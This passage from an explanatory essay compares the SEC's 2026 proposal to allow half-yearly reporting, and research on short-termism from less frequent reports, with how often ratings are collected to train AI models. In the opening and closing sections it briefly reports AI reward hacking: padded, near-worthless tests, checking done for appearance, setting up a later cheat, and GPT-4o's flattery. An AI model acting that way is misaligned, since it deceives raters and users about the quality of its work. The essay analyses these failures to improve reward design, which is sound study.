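The evidence that human raters mistake padding for care is indirect. GPT-5.1's calculator habit came from a reward that encouraged the appearance of checking. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, ordinary training produced many tests that were correct but nearly worthless, but the model gained from them mainly because they were easy to pass. Neither case involved human raters making that mistake. A direct test would be to give reviewers pairs of programs that differ only in redundant tests and comments, and see whether they prefer the longer one.

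If they did, the problem could be worse than in the corporate model. There, the poor company stops imitating the good one because spending $64 million is expensive for it. A language model can easily add extra comments, so a carelessly written program can look as thorough as a careful one, and reviewers eventually learn nothing from the amount of visible effort. Whoever reads the code later also has to get through the extra text. Farquhar and colleagues included a small penalty for long code in their reward, which would discourage padding but also some useful explanation. A reviewer could instead plant errors in a program and count how many the model's tests catch, because forty tests that all have the same answer would catch few of them.

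## Whether judging less often helps

Forecasts and deferred pay are both meant to bring later results into the judgement. Critics of quarterly earnings more often propose a simpler change, having companies report less often. Managers with two deadlines a year instead of four might feel less need to cut a good project to meet one. US rules required only half-yearly reports until 1970, and in 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies return to them.

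### Half-yearly reports in the United States

Companies have had to file annual reports since 1935, according to the history in the SEC's proposal, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). From 1946 some companies also had to disclose quarterly sales, but the SEC dropped that rule in 1953. In 1955 it began to require a half-yearly report of little more than sales, tax and profit. An SEC review in 1969 recommended regular quarterly reports, and in 1970 the agency introduced Form 10-Q, which companies still file after each of the first three quarters.

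In 2018 the SEC asked for comments on reporting less often, at the request of the first Trump administration. The answers were mixed, and the Biden administration withdrew the initiative in 2021, as the law firm Vinson & Elkins recounts in *Two Good to Be True?*

The SEC published its new proposal on May 5, 2026. Each year a company could tick a box on its annual report to file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. The new report would contain the same information as Form 10-Q, making it far more detailed than the half-yearly reports of 1955. The comment period closed on July 6, but the SEC had not adopted a final rule by late November. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman gave early 2027 as the expected date for final rules from the agency's current programme.

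### Arguments for and against the proposal

The clearest benefit is lower reporting costs. The SEC estimates that a company spends an average of $330,000 a year on three quarterly reports and would spend $132,000 on one half-yearly report. The $198,000 saved is about a tenth of one percent of yearly profit for the invented company that earns $50 million a quarter, but it could matter to a small company. According to a summary by MFA (2026), a trade association for investment funds, the SEC estimates total benefits of about $394 million a year and total costs of about $159 million. The benefits equal the cost of three quarterly reports at about 1,195 companies, the number the SEC assumes would file half-yearly, although it says it cannot predict how many would switch.

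Supporters also argue that quarterly reporting does not suit every business. Investors in a biotechnology company with no revenue, for example, may care more about its clinical trials than its quarterly results.

The SEC thinks that reporting less often could relieve some short-term pressure on managers, but is less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. It adds that executives' pay and companies' own earnings forecasts may matter more. In a survey by CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, 85 percent of respondents rated managers' incentives and pay as significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. Investors use quarterly reports, so they have a reason to defend them, but on this point they agree with the SEC, which wants to relax the rule.

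Opponents mostly object to the loss of information. In its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, calls quarterly reports an important reality check on share prices. It also doubts that the reports discourage many companies from going public. The Shadow SEC (2026), an independent group that comments on the agency's decisions, would keep quarterly reports compulsory, though it would rather make them optional, as proposed, than abolish them. It points out that US law does not require companies to announce all important news promptly.

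The SEC concedes that longer gaps between reports would favour investors who can buy other information, such as satellite images of retailers. It also acknowledges that some companies might choose half-yearly reports because their managers want to hide bad news. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), Wharton professors Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert argue that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The SEC's analysis cites a 2007 paper in which Lambert and colleagues found that better disclosure lowers the return investors demand from a company.

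By May 22 the SEC had received 310 comment letters, and 89 percent of them objected, according to the C. Aubrey Smith Center's *Comment letter analyses* (2026). Among the more substantive letters, only 40 percent objected. All the accounting firms supported the change, some with reservations, although they would probably lose fees for reviewing quarterly accounts.

### What happened when reporting frequency changed

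Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied US companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. They compared changes in investment at companies that began to report more often with changes at companies that did not, so a boom or recession that affected both groups equally would not distort the result. According to Vashishtha in Duke Fuqua's *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, annual capital investment at the companies that had to report more often fell by about 1.5 percent of assets, or about a sixth of the average of about 9 percent.

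More frequent reports might have helped investors stop managers from wasting money, much as earnings pressure does in Terry's model. But Kraft and colleagues also found that efficiency and sales growth declined afterwards, which would be surprising if companies had dropped only their worst projects. It is also unclear why managers would cancel a machine to raise current profit, since depreciation spreads its cost over several years and cancelling it raises current profit very little. They may have wanted to avoid the immediate expenses that new equipment can bring, such as hiring and training.

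The SEC summarises other research on the same period. Renhui Fu and colleagues found in 2020 that companies reporting more often produced less innovation. But in 2012, Fu and colleagues found that more frequent reports lowered companies' cost of raising money from shareholders, which should make more projects worth doing.

The United Kingdom began requiring companies to publish quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal studied both changes and, according to the SEC, found that the 2007 rule had no statistically significant effect on companies' investment, although more analysts followed companies after it took effect. Fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015, and those that stopped lost some of their analysts.

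Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues found more evidence of short-termism in the European Union. Companies that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports did more real earnings management, cutting discretionary spending and making more goods than they needed. Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes and deduct only the share for items sold. A factory with $10 million of fixed costs that makes and sells a million items deducts all $10 million. If it makes 1.25 million and still sells a million, it deducts $8 million, and profit rises by $2 million. The company is left with 250,000 unsold items, which it may have to store or sell cheaply.

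Peter Kajüter and colleagues compared companies in Singapore on either side of a threshold that determined which of them had to report quarterly. The requirement reduced the value of smaller companies, but the researchers found no sign that it led managers to invest short-sightedly, so the loss in value may have come from the extra costs of reporting.

An experiment can avoid many of these complications, because the researchers decide how often participants report. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, more frequent reporting made investment decisions modestly more short-termist. It did not reduce overinvestment, contrary to what defenders of quarterly reports expect. Letting participants announce nonbinding investment plans did reduce overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent.

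### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Ernstberger and colleagues examined actions that raise profit almost at once, while the British study examined investment. A company could overproduce at the end of every quarter and still build every factory it had planned, so both findings could be right.

British companies also had to report less than US companies. The British rule required only a general description of a company's position and of important events, and many companies gave no sales or profit figures. Managers cannot manipulate a quarterly profit figure they do not publish, so the British result is weak evidence about US companies, which have to publish one.

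Kraft and colleagues studied companies that did have to report profit, but investors then had much less other information. Some of the companies also moved from annual to half-yearly reports, which shortens the reporting period by six months, compared with three for a move from half-yearly to quarterly. The study's estimate may therefore be too large for the change the SEC is considering.

Dropping a requirement also does not simply reverse the effects of imposing it. Most British companies continued to report quarterly after 2014. When Austria relaxed its rule, most companies kept their quarterly reports but left out the explanatory notes. US companies could do the same, since the proposal does not restrict voluntary announcements. Larger companies already issue a separate earnings release with 92 percent of their reports, and many lenders require quarterly figures. If analysts kept forecasting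 each quarter's profit, managers would still have four targets a year.

Compulsory quarterly profit reports probably cause some short-termism, though nobody has a good estimate of how much in today's markets. There is less evidence that making the reports optional would remove much of it.

### Frequency and delay

Reporting less often makes judgements less frequent and lengthens the period each one covers. Only the longer period can bring a deferred cost into a judgement, and only if the cost appears before the period ends.

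Suppose a manager makes a harmful cut at a random time during a reporting period of T months, and the cost appears D months later. The chance that the same report includes both the saving and the cost is

1 − D/T, if D is less than T, and zero otherwise

| Cost appears after | Quarterly reports | Half-yearly reports | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 4 months | 0% | 33% | 67% |
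| 18 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half-yearly reports would help somewhat against tricks that reverse quickly. A company that persuades customers to order in March instead of April gains nothing if one report covers both months, but it still gains by moving July's orders into June. The real chances are also lower than those in the table, because managers tend to make such cuts near the end of a period, when they can see they will miss the target.

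A cost that takes 18 months to appear will be missing from the first report whether a company reports quarterly or half-yearly. If managers skip a repair in February and the pump fails in August of the next year, the first report shows only the saving. The failure appears in the seventh quarterly report or the fourth half-yearly one, so investors with half-yearly reports learn of it three months later than they would with quarterly ones.

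Fewer deadlines could still reduce harmful cuts, because a good quarter can offset a bad one. Suppose each quarter's profit differs from the forecast by a random amount, unrelated to the last, and managers make up every shortfall by cutting research. Half-yearly targets would then reduce the total cut in a year by about 29 percent (1 − 1/√2). The benefit would be smaller if each half-yearly figure mattered more to investors than a quarterly one. The SEC expects that share prices may move in larger jumps when reports are less frequent, and in Stein's model managers sacrifice more when investors give current earnings more weight.

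### Ratings per answer, per session and per project

Developers could also collect ratings less often, but that would not always lengthen the period each rating covers. Suppose an AI model helps a programmer write a billing program in five daily sessions of 20 answers each.

| When the programmer rates | Ratings | Consequences a rating can cover |
|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 100 | Those visible at once |
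| After every twentieth answer, judging only that answer | 5 | Those visible at once |
| After each session, judging the session | 5 | Those that appear that day |
| When the project is finished | 1 | Those that appear that week |
| Six weeks after the project | 1 | Those that appear within six weeks of its end |

Rating every twentieth answer only makes verdicts rarer. Rating each session produces just as few verdicts, but each one covers more answers. If a mistake causes trouble ten answers later, the formula for reports gives a session rating a 50 percent chance of covering both the mistake and the trouble, and a project rating a 90 percent chance. Rating a single answer can't cover both. Half-yearly reporting resembles session rating because it produces fewer verdicts than quarterly reporting, and each covers a somewhat longer period.

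Session and project ratings are still given when the work ends. If the program stores the sales tax rate in nine places and the rate changes three weeks after delivery, only the rating given six weeks after delivery can reflect the trouble this causes. If the rate changes after two years, none of these ratings will. Waiting also helps only if the rater learns something in the meantime. Customers in the shopping experiment revised their ratings because they found out whether their purchase met the requirement. A programmer who has not opened the billing program since delivery has nothing new to report after six weeks.

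When each rating covers more work, it is harder to tell which answer caused a bad result. In the earlier illustration, developers needed about 16 users per group to detect a harmful answer whose effect they could measure separately. On the same assumptions, they would need about 310 sessions per group if each rating covered 20 answers, and about 1,570 projects per group if it covered 100. Training on whole projects also gives an AI agent more opportunity to benefit from an early step that sets up a later cheat, as Farquhar and colleagues found in their camera experiment.

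A late rating does not have to cover more work. The programmer could rate one part of the program, such as the tax calculation, after having to change it. The rating would then be based on a longer period but still be specific to that part.

Developers could do this and still use quick ratings, which reveal faults that show at once, such as the flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI noticed within days. But if quick ratings carried most of the weight in training, the model would still learn mainly from them, just as managers would still have quarterly targets if their company filed half-yearly reports but announced its earnings every quarter.
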